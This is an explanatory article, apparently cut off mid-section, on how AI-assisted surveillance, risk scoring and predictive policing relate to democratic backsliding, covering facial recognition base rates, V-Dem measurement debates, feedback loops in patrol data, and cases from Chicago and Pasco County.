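# AI-assisted policing and administration and gradual democratic backsliding

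## Democratic backsliding and the AI tools that states use on their own residents

Police forces, welfare agencies and immigration authorities in many democracies use software to help decide whom to watch, question, investigate or detain. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, meaning systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some is much older and simpler. This software lets the executive, the branch of the state that carries out the laws and commands the police, know more about individual residents and do more to them. Democracies rely on courts, parliaments, journalists and voters to limit that power. Democratic backsliding occurs when people who hold office gradually weaken the institutions that keep a government removable and bound by law. Countries where those limits have already eroded appear more likely to import surveillance AI, so purchasing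 data alone cannot show whether the technology causes backsliding or backsliding leads to the purchases, as Olvera (2024) pointed out in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*.

### How elected governments weaken democracy

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defined backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. Bermeo thought the term too broad to be useful in practice until it was broken down, since it covers monarchs, presidents and generals alike. She examined six varieties. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended military coups, blatant election-day fraud, and executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution in a single act, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. The other three had persisted or grown: coups whose leaders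 promise a quick return to elections, manipulation of elections long before polling day, and executive aggrandisement.

Executive aggrandisement is the form of democratic backsliding that bears most directly on policing and administration. An elected executive stays in office and weakens the checks on its own power one by one, so that the opposition loses the means to challenge it. The process is distinctive in its legal form. Each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a lawful decree from a freely elected official, so the executive can present it as the will of the people.

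Bermeo's fullest example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party won the 2002 election and raised its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2010 a referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, after which the president could name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law let the national intelligence agency collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission or review. This power did not require AI, but it mattered because the courts that might have limited it were losing their independence.

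Backsliding is gradual partly because of foreign pressure. Aid sanctions made coups costly and election monitors made crude fraud risky, so ambitious leaders moved to methods that outsiders find harder to condemn. Small steps also split the opposition at home. Few people will protest over the membership of an electoral commission. The harm in court-packing is easier to explain, but a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who object as special interests or tools of a discredited old order. Aggrandisement also tends to happen where a majority already supports the executive. Bermeo calls the likely outcome "fragmented resistance".

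Backsliding is harder to identify when it happens through legal changes. Established democracies often amend their laws on elections, communications and associations, usually for harmless reasons, and a bad purpose is hard to prove. This is partly why scholars still dispute how to recognise and measure backsliding while it is under way. Bermeo saw an advantage in the slow pace, because some institutions survive long enough to correct others and opponents can win power back while elections remain competitive. One of the hopeful examples was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a legislative supermajority at the end of 2015. The government kept control of the courts, however, and stripped the new legislature of its powers.

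### Three directions of accountability

Venezuela's opposition had won through one kind of check on government and lost through another. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) distinguishes these kinds of check. It defines accountability as the constraints a government faces in practice because it must justify its actions and may be sanctioned for them, and it sorts those constraints by direction. Horizontal accountability comes from other state bodies, namely legislatures, courts, auditors and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public authorities). Vertical accountability comes from voters, through elections and political parties. Diagonal accountability comes from the press, civil society organisations and politically active citizens.

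Journalists, voters and courts can each check a government in different ways. Journalists can publish evidence of misconduct, but they cannot fine or dismiss anyone. Voters can remove a government, but they depend on others to learn what it did. Courts can order an agency to stop, though usually only after somebody brings a case. Checking an abuse involves detection (noticing it), disclosure (making it public) and correction (making it stop), and one institution rarely does all three. For example, claimants' complaints might help a reporter or auditor discover that a welfare system is faulty, but the system might still run for years until a court or parliament intervenes.

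The directions of accountability can also change separately. Lührmann and colleagues' measurements show that horizontal accountability in South Africa began to improve in 1984, with attempts at reform from above. Diagonal accountability followed in 1990, after the release of political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections. Decline can be just as uneven. *Democracy in Trouble* compared countries and found that incumbents often targeted the media, civil society and the judiciary, all of which an executive can weaken while elections go ahead on schedule. In Ecuador under Rafael Correa, another of Bermeo's cases, the state could dissolve any citizens' organisation that it judged to have strayed from its original purpose.

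Officials inside the executive are another restraint on it, one that fits none of the three directions. The executive relies on them to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, delay, ask awkward questions or leak.

### What the tools do

State software of this sort performs four functions, often in combination.

AI tools can give a person or place a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of crime, fraud or another event. A police department can rank city blocks by expected burglaries and send patrols to those at the top of the list, and a welfare agency can rank claimants by fraud risk and send investigators to those with the highest scores.

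Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by in real time and compares them with a watchlist of people the system is set to look for. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored photograph or recording with a database after the event. Data matching compares records, for example by checking the income a person reported to a benefits office against their tax return and treating a mismatch as a reason to act.

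Software can link files from separate agencies, or files bought from companies, so that one query returns a person's address, car, employer and benefits. An agency may have had a sound reason to collect each file, but the new risk comes from combining them and from function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the approved one.

The most recent AI tools can read, write and act. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as making surveillance cheap and scalable, partly because language software can search millions of messages for keywords or sentiment. According to Tokson's *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), police in cities such as Chicago and New York can search processed video footage for a particular car or item of clothing. Software can also flag a car that sits in a shop's car park after closing time. An AI agent, a system that carries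 out a long task on its own, could in principle open a case file, query other databases, draft a decision and send it.

Governments' known uses of the newest AI systems are more routine. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) draws on a survey of members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. The survey found that 64% used generative AI, which produces text or images, for at least one purpose. The most common use was helping civil servants draft text and find information (20 of 36 countries), followed by producing reports and summaries that inform decisions (15 of 36). The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so they provide little information about governments' use of AI agents.

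Most past cases involved older technology still. In a review of 200 government uses, which it did not present as a representative sample, the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* found long-standing rule-based systems, selective machine learning and limited generative AI. The best-known scandals show a similar mixture:

- **Fixed rules.** Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients false debt notices, ran on arithmetic: it spread a year's income evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, applied preset rules to discrepancies in claims.
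- **Machine learning,** in which software derives its own rule from past examples. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit applications for checking, although officials also picked out families by hand. Rotterdam trained a model on its earlier welfare investigations. Modern facial recognition depends on machine learning throughout.
- **In between, or unknown.** Predictive policing programs have mostly fitted statistical models to crime records. The Dutch state never disclosed the model behind SyRI, a system that linked databases to find possible fraud, so outsiders could not establish how it worked.

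More sophisticated tools have not consistently done more harm. Most of the tools in this history were simple, and anyone forecasting the effects of more capable AI has to argue from that record.

### False positives, thresholds and base rates

A facial recognition system converts each face into a string of numbers and calculates how similar that string is to those for the watchlist photographs. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. The London Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a minimum threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of roughly 16,800 people for deployments in early January. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (people flagged by mistake) but also misses more wanted people. Agencies that use risk scores face the same trade-off when they decide how high a score must be before they investigate.

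The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people checked who really are what the system is looking for. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. The system catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It then gives 90 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones from the other 999,900 people. More than half of its alerts are wrong despite the low error rate, because innocent people far outnumber wanted ones.

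In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of wanted people whom the system catches and *f* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Small changes in *b* or *f* move the result a long way:

| Wanted people per million faces | Wrongly flagged share of the rest | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
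|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 90 | 3 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.0003% | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The Metropolitan Police reported the 0.0003% false alert rate for more than three million scanned faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is about a thirtieth of the rate in the worked example. An average can obscure how errors are distributed between groups. Eight of the ten false alerts in that period involved black people, which the force attributed to a very small sample and called statistically insignificant.

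Two facial recognition trials in London come close to a natural experiment on base rates, meaning the share of people scanned who are on a watchlist. In Croydon, a south London borough, police fixed cameras to lampposts for six months and scanned almost half a million faces, with one false alert by the force's own account. *England* (2026), from the civil liberties group Statewatch, noted that the force had not released the full evaluation. The British interior ministry's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) describes a trial at London stations in which the railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces, also got one false match, and made no arrests directly from the technology. The two systems wrongly flagged people at about the same tiny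 rate. Almost every alert in Croydon was presumably right, while *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported no correct alerts in the first 330,000 railway scans. Most likely, far fewer people on the watchlist passed the station cameras, but a system that missed them would have produced the same figures, because police cannot count the wanted people whom the cameras fail to notice.

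A correct alert is also not enough to justify an arrest. Four Metropolitan Police deployments on 6 and 8 January 2026 scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of them confirmed as false. Fifteen alerts led to an arrest and fourteen to no action. The harm a false positive does depends largely on human review, the requirement that an official examine a system's output before the state acts on it. A mistaken alert may lead to a few minutes' conversation with an officer, while a mistaken data match that automatically triggers a debt notice can do far more harm.

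Better accuracy reduces these errors, and Statewatch concedes that it will make objections based on inaccuracy less and less convincing. But better accuracy does not limit whom the police can target, because they compile the watchlist that even a flawless system would use.

### How far the tools had spread by 2026

By 2025, 35 of the 36 OECD countries with survey data used AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part. In England and Wales, Statewatch counted 14 police forces that had used live facial recognition by June 2026, and the Home Office was paying to triple the number of camera vans. In the United States, Tokson reports that hundreds of state and local agencies use facial recognition. The FBI's declared uses of AI rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

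Controls have arrived more slowly. Statewatch reported that by June 2026 police in England and Wales had scanned millions of faces, while the government was still only planning a law to govern facial recognition and a single regulator to oversee it. The Home Office added in November that the regulator would be able to seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. Local councils have also begun to use facial recognition. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found more than 100 such cameras each in Preston and North Tyneside. Auditors, reporters and courts cannot examine a tool unless they know it exists, and few governments make that easy to find out. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 14 require a risk assessment before deployment, 11 conduct audits afterwards, and 6 keep an open register of algorithms in use.

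## How to tell backsliding from error, unfairness and ordinary policing

Critics of government software often make four complaints at once: that it makes mistakes, treats some groups worse than others, intrudes on private life, and weakens democracy. One system can have all four problems, but they have different causes and remedies.

An administrative error is a wrong result about a particular person, such as a demand for money that the person never owed. Better data, an appeal or a refund can correct it. Discrimination places heavier burdens on one group without good reason, and it can happen even if the system's average error rate is low. Intrusive but lawful policing may involve neither error nor discrimination. Police who scan thousands of faces to find one wanted person may act within the law and identify everyone correctly, in which case the objection is about privacy. Backsliding weakens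 people's ability to restrain or remove the government. These categories can overlap. For instance, if an ethnic minority mostly votes for the opposition, a discriminatory system that frightens its members away from polling stations also distorts the election.

### A test with three conditions

Bermeo's definition of backsliding is about institutions, so it does not settle whether a particular camera or risk score contributes to it. A test for a single use of software can have three conditions, all of which must hold:

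1. The use burdens political competition, protest, the press or a check on the executive.
2. The people it harms cannot get it corrected by ordinary means.
3. It persists or spreads.

A burden is any harm, risk or difficulty that makes people less likely to engage in political activity such as speech, protest or reporting. This includes the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or protest because they expect the state to watch or punish them. The burden has to fall on the political activity itself. Police burden the press when they search a journalist's phone records to find a source, even if they never arrest anyone, but not when they arrest the journalist for drink-driving.

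Every democracy commits abuses and repairs them through complaints, appeals, lawsuits, audits, press coverage and votes. Backsliding differs in that these ordinary means of correction fail to work in practice or in time. A right of appeal is useless to people who do not know that they are on a watchlist, and a court ruling issued after an election comes too late for a candidate whose rally was cancelled.

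A use persists if the agency continues it after someone exposes it, and it spreads if other agencies adopt it or officials extend it to new groups. This condition would exclude a government that used facial recognition once, to keep opposition organisers away from the polls, and then switched it off. That would be election-rigging, which can be condemned without a test for gradual decline.

The first condition can help bring about the second. A government that monitors journalists' sources burdens the press and makes it less likely that anyone will learn of the monitoring and stop it. The test works better in hindsight, though, because when an agency first switches a system on, observers can judge whom it burdens but can only guess whether the remedies will work and the use will last.

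### Two imaginary systems

A hypothetical tax office checks all 10 million taxpayers by a crude method and sends false bills to 2% of them, or 200,000 people. Some fall into serious debt. The errors affect government and opposition supporters in the same proportion, and nobody's political activity changes their chance of getting a bill. The first condition fails, so this is large-scale error, not backsliding. Australia's Robodebt was closer to this case than to the next one, although it affected only welfare recipients. That judgment would change if the government lost in court and kept sending the bills, because the executive would then be defying a check on its power.

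Police might have cameras that never misidentify anyone but use them only at opposition rallies. At one rally, they identify all 5,000 people, check each of them for unpaid fines, tax arrears and lapsed permits, and prosecute every offence they find. If 6% of the crowd has committed such an offence, 300 people face a penalty, and all of them are guilty. The government's supporters offend at the same rate, but police don't use the cameras at their rallies. This is selective enforcement, which means applying a general rule mainly to people chosen for their group or politics. It makes people more likely to be penalised if they attend opposition rallies, so it meets the first condition, and it meets the third if police repeat it.

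It probably meets the second condition too, because a guilty protester can't use the usual defence of proving the accusation false, as a taxpayer can when billed for money that was never owed. The protester would have to show that police left other guilty people alone, and the police hold the records that could prove it.

Greater accuracy has opposite effects in the two cases. A better matching method would spare most of the 200,000 taxpayers. At the rally, cameras that recognised only half the crowd would lead to about 150 penalties, while perfect cameras would lead to 300. One can tell little about democratic harm from an error rate without also knowing whom the agency targets and whether a court or auditor can examine that choice.

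### Whether backsliding requires intent

There is a reasonable case for requiring intent before calling something backsliding. Intent helps predict how a government will respond to correction. A government that sets out to weaken its opponents will look for another tool when a court takes one away, while one that made a mistake has less reason to resist fixing it. Without this requirement, a careless agency whose software keeps losing applications for demonstrations could be classed with a would-be autocrat.

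The main difficulty is proving intent, because even specialists struggle to judge motives. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), run from the University of Gothenburg, rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. For an election to get the top rating for being free and fair, any faults must have been "largely unintentional". The political scientists Little and Meng point out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that well-informed experts can disagree widely about what that phrase means. With software, more than one person may be responsible for the result. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced authoritarian uses of six AI systems to choices by developers, administrators and users. Intent also makes no difference to people who stay away from a protest out of fear, and a tool that well-meaning officials build may pass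 to successors with worse motives.

Harmless steps can also add up to backsliding. Suppose police install number-plate cameras to find stolen cars. A year later they start keeping the records for longer because detectives find them useful. A second agency gets access to trace debtors. Eventually a police unit looks up every car parked near a demonstration. Nobody planned to monitor the opposition, and each official could defend their own decision. A reviewer who judged each step separately, whether by intent or by effect, might approve nearly all of them, so the sequence needs to be judged as a whole.

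V-Dem takes a similar approach to countries. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), it looks for yearly changes of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts a country as declining once these add up to more than 0.1 within several years. Treating smaller totals as noise prevents false alarms but delays the finding. For example, the 2026 edition was the first to list the United Kingdom as declining, though it measured the decline from 2020.

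On balance, effect is a better standard than intent for deciding whether backsliding has occurred. Intent still matters for assigning blame and for judging whether the use of a system will continue. Effect and intent also converge over time. Ministers may not foresee that cameras will frighten protesters away, but they are choosing that effect if they keep using the cameras after a court or newspaper has demonstrated it. But effects can be hard to see early, because it is difficult to count the people who stayed at home. A leaked instruction to target the opposition would therefore justify stopping a system before anyone had measured the damage.

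### Two objections

These conditions do not make all policing suspect. Police routinely close roads for marches, film crowds and arrest people who hold political opinions. But most police work does not meet the first condition, and in a country with working courts, much of the rest does not meet the second. The lamppost cameras in Croydon intruded on many people, but no published evidence shows that they deterred anyone from taking part in politics. People can object to them on privacy grounds without calling them backsliding.

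The objection is stronger at demonstrations, where almost any police presence imposes some burden. The test sets no minimum burden, so two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the burden was large enough. In those cases, a lot depends on whether the organisers can challenge the police and win before the event.

The other objection is that "backsliding" is just a label for policies the speaker dislikes. People do use the word that way, but the three conditions do not depend on whether a policy is harsh or generous. If a parliament voted for mass deportations that many people consider cruel, that alone would not be backsliding, so long as courts could hear each case and opponents could campaign to reverse the law. A generous benefit could meet all three conditions if the government used risk scores to pay it sooner in districts that had voted for the governing party,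 hid the scores from auditors, and extended the scheme after a newspaper exposed it. One safeguard against applying the word selectively is to imagine the parties swapped. Someone who condemns facial recognition at Budapest Pride should apply the same conditions to a march in London, whatever the marchers' cause.

Whoever applies the conditions will have political opinions. Political scientists have argued at length about how much such opinions distort measurements of democracy.

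### The dispute over expert ratings

Much of the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy comes from experts' answers to questions about individual countries. V-Dem typically has five to ten experts for each observation, and their answers commonly have a standard deviation of 20 to 25% of the scale. V-Dem corrects statistically for experts who are habitually harsh or lenient, but the correction assumes that their standards stay constant over time. In 2024 Little and Meng argued that those standards may have shifted. As newspapers wrote more about backsliding, experts may have noticed more of it or judged the same conduct more severely.

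Little and Meng looked at indicators that don't rely much on judgement. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They tried to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but fewer had been murdered since about 2008. Overall, Little and Meng found little sign of global democratic decline over the preceding decade. They did not deny that particular countries, such as Hungary, had backslid, and they could not rule out a decline that only expert judgement would detect.

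V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), which places the dispute within an older trade-off between covering more of what democracy involves and leaving less room for bias. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, questioned whether biased experts could explain the different trend reported by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices and found that backsliding was real, but that it began later and was milder than some of the indices implied. The disagreement is mostly about the global average. Little and Meng (2024) write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that everyone agrees backsliding is under way in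 at least some countries.

Election counts are particularly weak as a measure of backsliding through state software, because none of Little and Meng's indicators would move directly if police began to scan protesters' faces or an agency ignored its auditor. Little and Meng would answer, fairly, that a government which gains from such tactics should start to win more elections, but the gain could take years to appear and would be hard to separate from other influences on voters. Expert ratings do cover civil liberties and oversight, but one score per country per year cannot be used to identify which tool or agency caused a change. Democratic Erosion (2024), in a brief for policymakers, recommends both kinds of measure for tracking trends across countries, and records of individual events for learning how erosion and resistance happen in practice. Histories of particular systems are few and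 unrepresentative, but they suit this question better than national scores.

### V-Dem's latest ratings

National scores are still useful for judging the conditions in which an agency operates. The table gives V-Dem's ratings for the end of 2025 on two indices, each running from 0 to 1. The second covers limits on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law, so it is more relevant to whether people can get an abuse corrected. V-Dem calls a country an electoral democracy if it has free and fair elections but weaker limits on the executive than a liberal democracy, and an electoral autocracy if its multiparty elections fall short of being free and fair.

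| Country | Liberal democracy index (rank out of 179) | Limits, liberties and rule of law | Category | Current decline measured from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.79 (12th) | 0.96 | Liberal democracy | None |
| Netherlands | 0.77 (18th) | 0.94 | Liberal democracy | None |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 (30th) | 0.90 | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 2020 |
| United States | 0.57 (51st) | 0.75 | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 2023 |
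| Hungary | 0.32 (94th) | 0.67 | Electoral autocracy | 2009 |

Australia and the Netherlands had two of the best-known welfare scandals, yet both rank near the top for democracy. This fits the view that a state can do grave administrative harm while its democracy stays largely intact. Britain's score for limits on the executive also remains high, and Nord and colleagues attribute the country's democratic decline largely to losses in freedom of expression and the media. A country can also leave the list of decliners without recovering. Turkey is no longer on it because its decline ended in a stable autocracy, with a score of 0.11.

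The American score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year drop in V-Dem's records for the country, which go back to 1789. The rating for legislative limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the rating for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. On these figures, a person harmed by federal software would have better prospects in court than in Congress. Election results alone would give a different impression, because the ruling party lost the presidency in 2024. Little and Meng's index counts such a loss in a country's favour, though they warn against using the index to score single countries.

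V-Dem's leaders disagree about how far democracy has declined worldwide. The main text of the 2026 report emphasises averages weighted by population, which put democracy back at its 1978 level. Counting every country equally puts it at its 1995 level. In a commentary printed in the same volume, four of the project's five principal investigators call some of the conclusions overstated. They note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score in 2025. They endorse the American finding, although it rests partly on expert judgements of the kind Little and Meng distrust, made in a year of intense press coverage. V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 vote. That score predates the November 2026 midterms, and Hungary's predates its April 2026 election.

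## Predictive policing: suspicion based on statistics

Predictive policing uses statistics to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it, so that police can act beforehand. Police use place-based predictions to decide where to send officers. They use person-based predictions to make lists of people, and officers may then turn up at those people's homes.

### From crime records to a patrol or a visit

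The best-known place-based program was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which American police forces bought from a private company. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its algorithm came from earthquake research and treats each crime as a shock that makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested this method on squares 150 metres wide. The expected rate of crime in a square at time *t* was

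*μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's long-term background rate, estimated from the previous year's records. Each earlier crime, at time *tᵢ*, adds a temporary increase, where *θ* is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off and *ω* is the speed at which the effect fades. Once a day the software ranked all the squares in a police division, and officers received a map of the top twenty at roll call. Commanders told them to spend their spare time in those squares and let them choose their tactics.

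In 2013 the Chicago police department and the Illinois Institute of Technology used records of who had been arrested with whom to create the Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders, who decided what to do about them. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, noted that the people listed were not necessarily on probation or parole, or known to be especially active criminals. One person on the list, Robert McDaniel, was 22 and had no violent record when a police commander visited him unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

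Low base rates are a serious problem for lists of this kind. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have only a 1% chance of it in a year. If police visited 100 such people, about 99 of the visits would concern a homicide that was not going to happen that year.

### How patrols shape the records

Police records show the crimes that police know about, which depend partly on where officers have been. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past habits have left 60 recorded incidents in district A and 40 in district B. Officers find 10 incidents a day wherever they go, and nobody else reports any. The record after 30 days depends on how commanders assign the patrols:

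| Patrol rule | Record in A | Record in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Patrols follow each district's share of records | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Patrols split equally | 210 | 190 | 52.5% |

Under the first rule, a modest difference in old records grows until it looks like overwhelming evidence that A is the dangerous district. In this feedback loop, predictions determine where police look, and what police find there becomes the data for the next prediction. Under the second rule, the gap does not widen, but the original error never goes away.

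Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the second rule mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, visits the matching district, and adds another ball of that colour if they find a crime there. If both districts have equal crime, district A's long-run share of the balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set entirely by the starting records. If A starts with 60 balls and the other district with 40, A's share will usually end up between 50% and 70%, with an average of 60%, however long the process runs.

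The result is worse when crime rates differ slightly. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. Each visit there adds slightly more crime to the record on average, and the larger record leads to more visits.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose one district has twice as much crime as the other, so that a patrol has a 20% chance of finding crime there and a 10% chance in the quieter district, and the software gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. The quieter district has a third of the crime, so it should get 33% of the patrols. By Ensign and colleagues' formula it ends up with about 27%, which is still too low but far from the result of a runaway loop.

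They also proposed that the software ignore a larger share of police discoveries in districts that police visit more often. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, it should discard 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This correction recovered the true rates in simulations. However, it assumes that officers and residents record crime at rates that match the true ones, which the researchers acknowledged is doubtful.

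A study of Oakland, California, gave evidence that real police data could start such a loop. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents for drug patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When they assumed that a patrol increased the crimes observed in a targeted square by 20%, the algorithm predicted steadily more crime in the squares it had already chosen.

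The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, pointed out that this work did not involve predictions any police force had used. Critics also questioned whether people take drugs near home, as the estimates assumed. HRDAG, the research group behind the Oakland study, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most of the recorded offences were for possession, and that the loop would appear even if the starting data were perfectly representative.

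The choice of drug crime matters more than either of these points. Police mostly learn of drug possession by looking for it, but they usually learn of a burglary from the victim. The Los Angeles trials of the same algorithm covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which the loop should be much weaker. Lum and Isaac showed what happens when police use the method for an offence to which it is poorly suited.

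PredPol defended its algorithm by saying that it used no data on race, which "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". That does not follow in a segregated city, where a person's address is a strong clue to their race. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that The Markup's investigation found far more predictions in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white, often by orders of magnitude. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in how often residents are victims of crime, but a count of predictions cannot show how much.

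Police can create the same loop without any software, since commanders have long sent patrols to places with many recent crimes, a practice called hot-spot policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), one of the few recent evaluations, compared this practice with predictive policing in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate and developed less bias on average. But its bias grew faster, so it might have become the more biased method in a longer simulation.

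### Whether prediction reduced crime

The field trials are old and tested simpler software than police can buy today, but they are still the best evidence on whether prediction gives police any benefit to weigh against its harms to residents.

The first published randomised trial of predictive policing took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, and researchers at RAND, an American research institute, evaluated it two years later. Three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month, based on past crimes, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and the season. Three similar districts used conventional maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. The researchers found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

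This was a weak test, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected in six districts with small and variable crime counts. Commanders also never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and the hours devoted to the programme fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% compared with their control districts. The improvement did not last, and RAND could not tell whether the maps, the tactics or the extra hours had produced it. The model's predicted hot spots also changed little from month to month, so officers may have learned little from them that they could not have learned from an ordinary crime map.

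Mohler and colleagues reported better results from three divisions of the Los Angeles police. On each of 510 days, a random draw decided whether officers got a map made by the algorithm or one made by a human crime analyst. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Patrols using the algorithm's maps were associated with an average 7.4% reduction in crime, while the effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. In a separate test in one Los Angeles division and in Kent, England, officers could not see the predictions, and the algorithm correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did.

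The 7.4% needs some care because it comes from relating crime to the time officers spent in the marked squares, not from simply comparing crime totals on the two kinds of day. In the Foothill division, which had 62 days of each kind, police recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. Saunders and colleagues also noted that developers of predictive policing software were among the study's authors. The finding on accuracy is more secure, though accuracy was low in absolute terms. In the Southwest division, on the 117 days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, its squares contained 46 of 986 crimes, or 4.7%. Squares chosen at random would have contained about 1%.

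In 2023 The Markup's reporters checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, over most of 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. The Los Angeles figures were not very different, with about one crime for every hundred squares the algorithm marked in Southwest. Crime in any one small square on any one shift is rare, so almost every forecast will fail even if the method beats guesswork. Police can reasonably use such forecasts to choose a patrol route, but the forecasts give them almost no reason to suspect a particular person in the square.

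Saunders and colleagues' evaluation of Chicago's list is more troubling because the consequences fell on individuals. They compared the 426 people on the list with others who had similar records and found that those on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for shootings. The list had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate. Interviews and observations of police meetings suggested that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases, which could explain the arrests. If so, officers used a tool for preventing violence to generate suspicion, without any formal decision to change its purpose. The city's inspector general later reported that police had retired the list in 2019.

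### Pasco County

The effects of person-based prediction on people are most fully documented in Pasco County, Florida. Chris Nocco became sheriff there in 2011 and set up a programme called Intelligence-Led Policing. His office used an algorithm to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), published by the law firm that later sued the sheriff, quotes one of the firm's lawyers calling the tool "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". The office also identified schoolchildren as at risk of becoming criminals. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*, one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a personal crime was enough to flag a pupil.

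Deputies repeatedly visited the people on the offender list at home, often at odd hours. If someone refused to cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets or tinted car windows. A former deputy said their orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", according to the Institute for Justice (2021), the non-profit firm that brought the case. Relatives suffered as well. Darlene Deegan's son, who was addicted to opioids, was on the list. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) describes three years of visits to her house, sometimes day after day, and $3,000 in fines for petty code violations.

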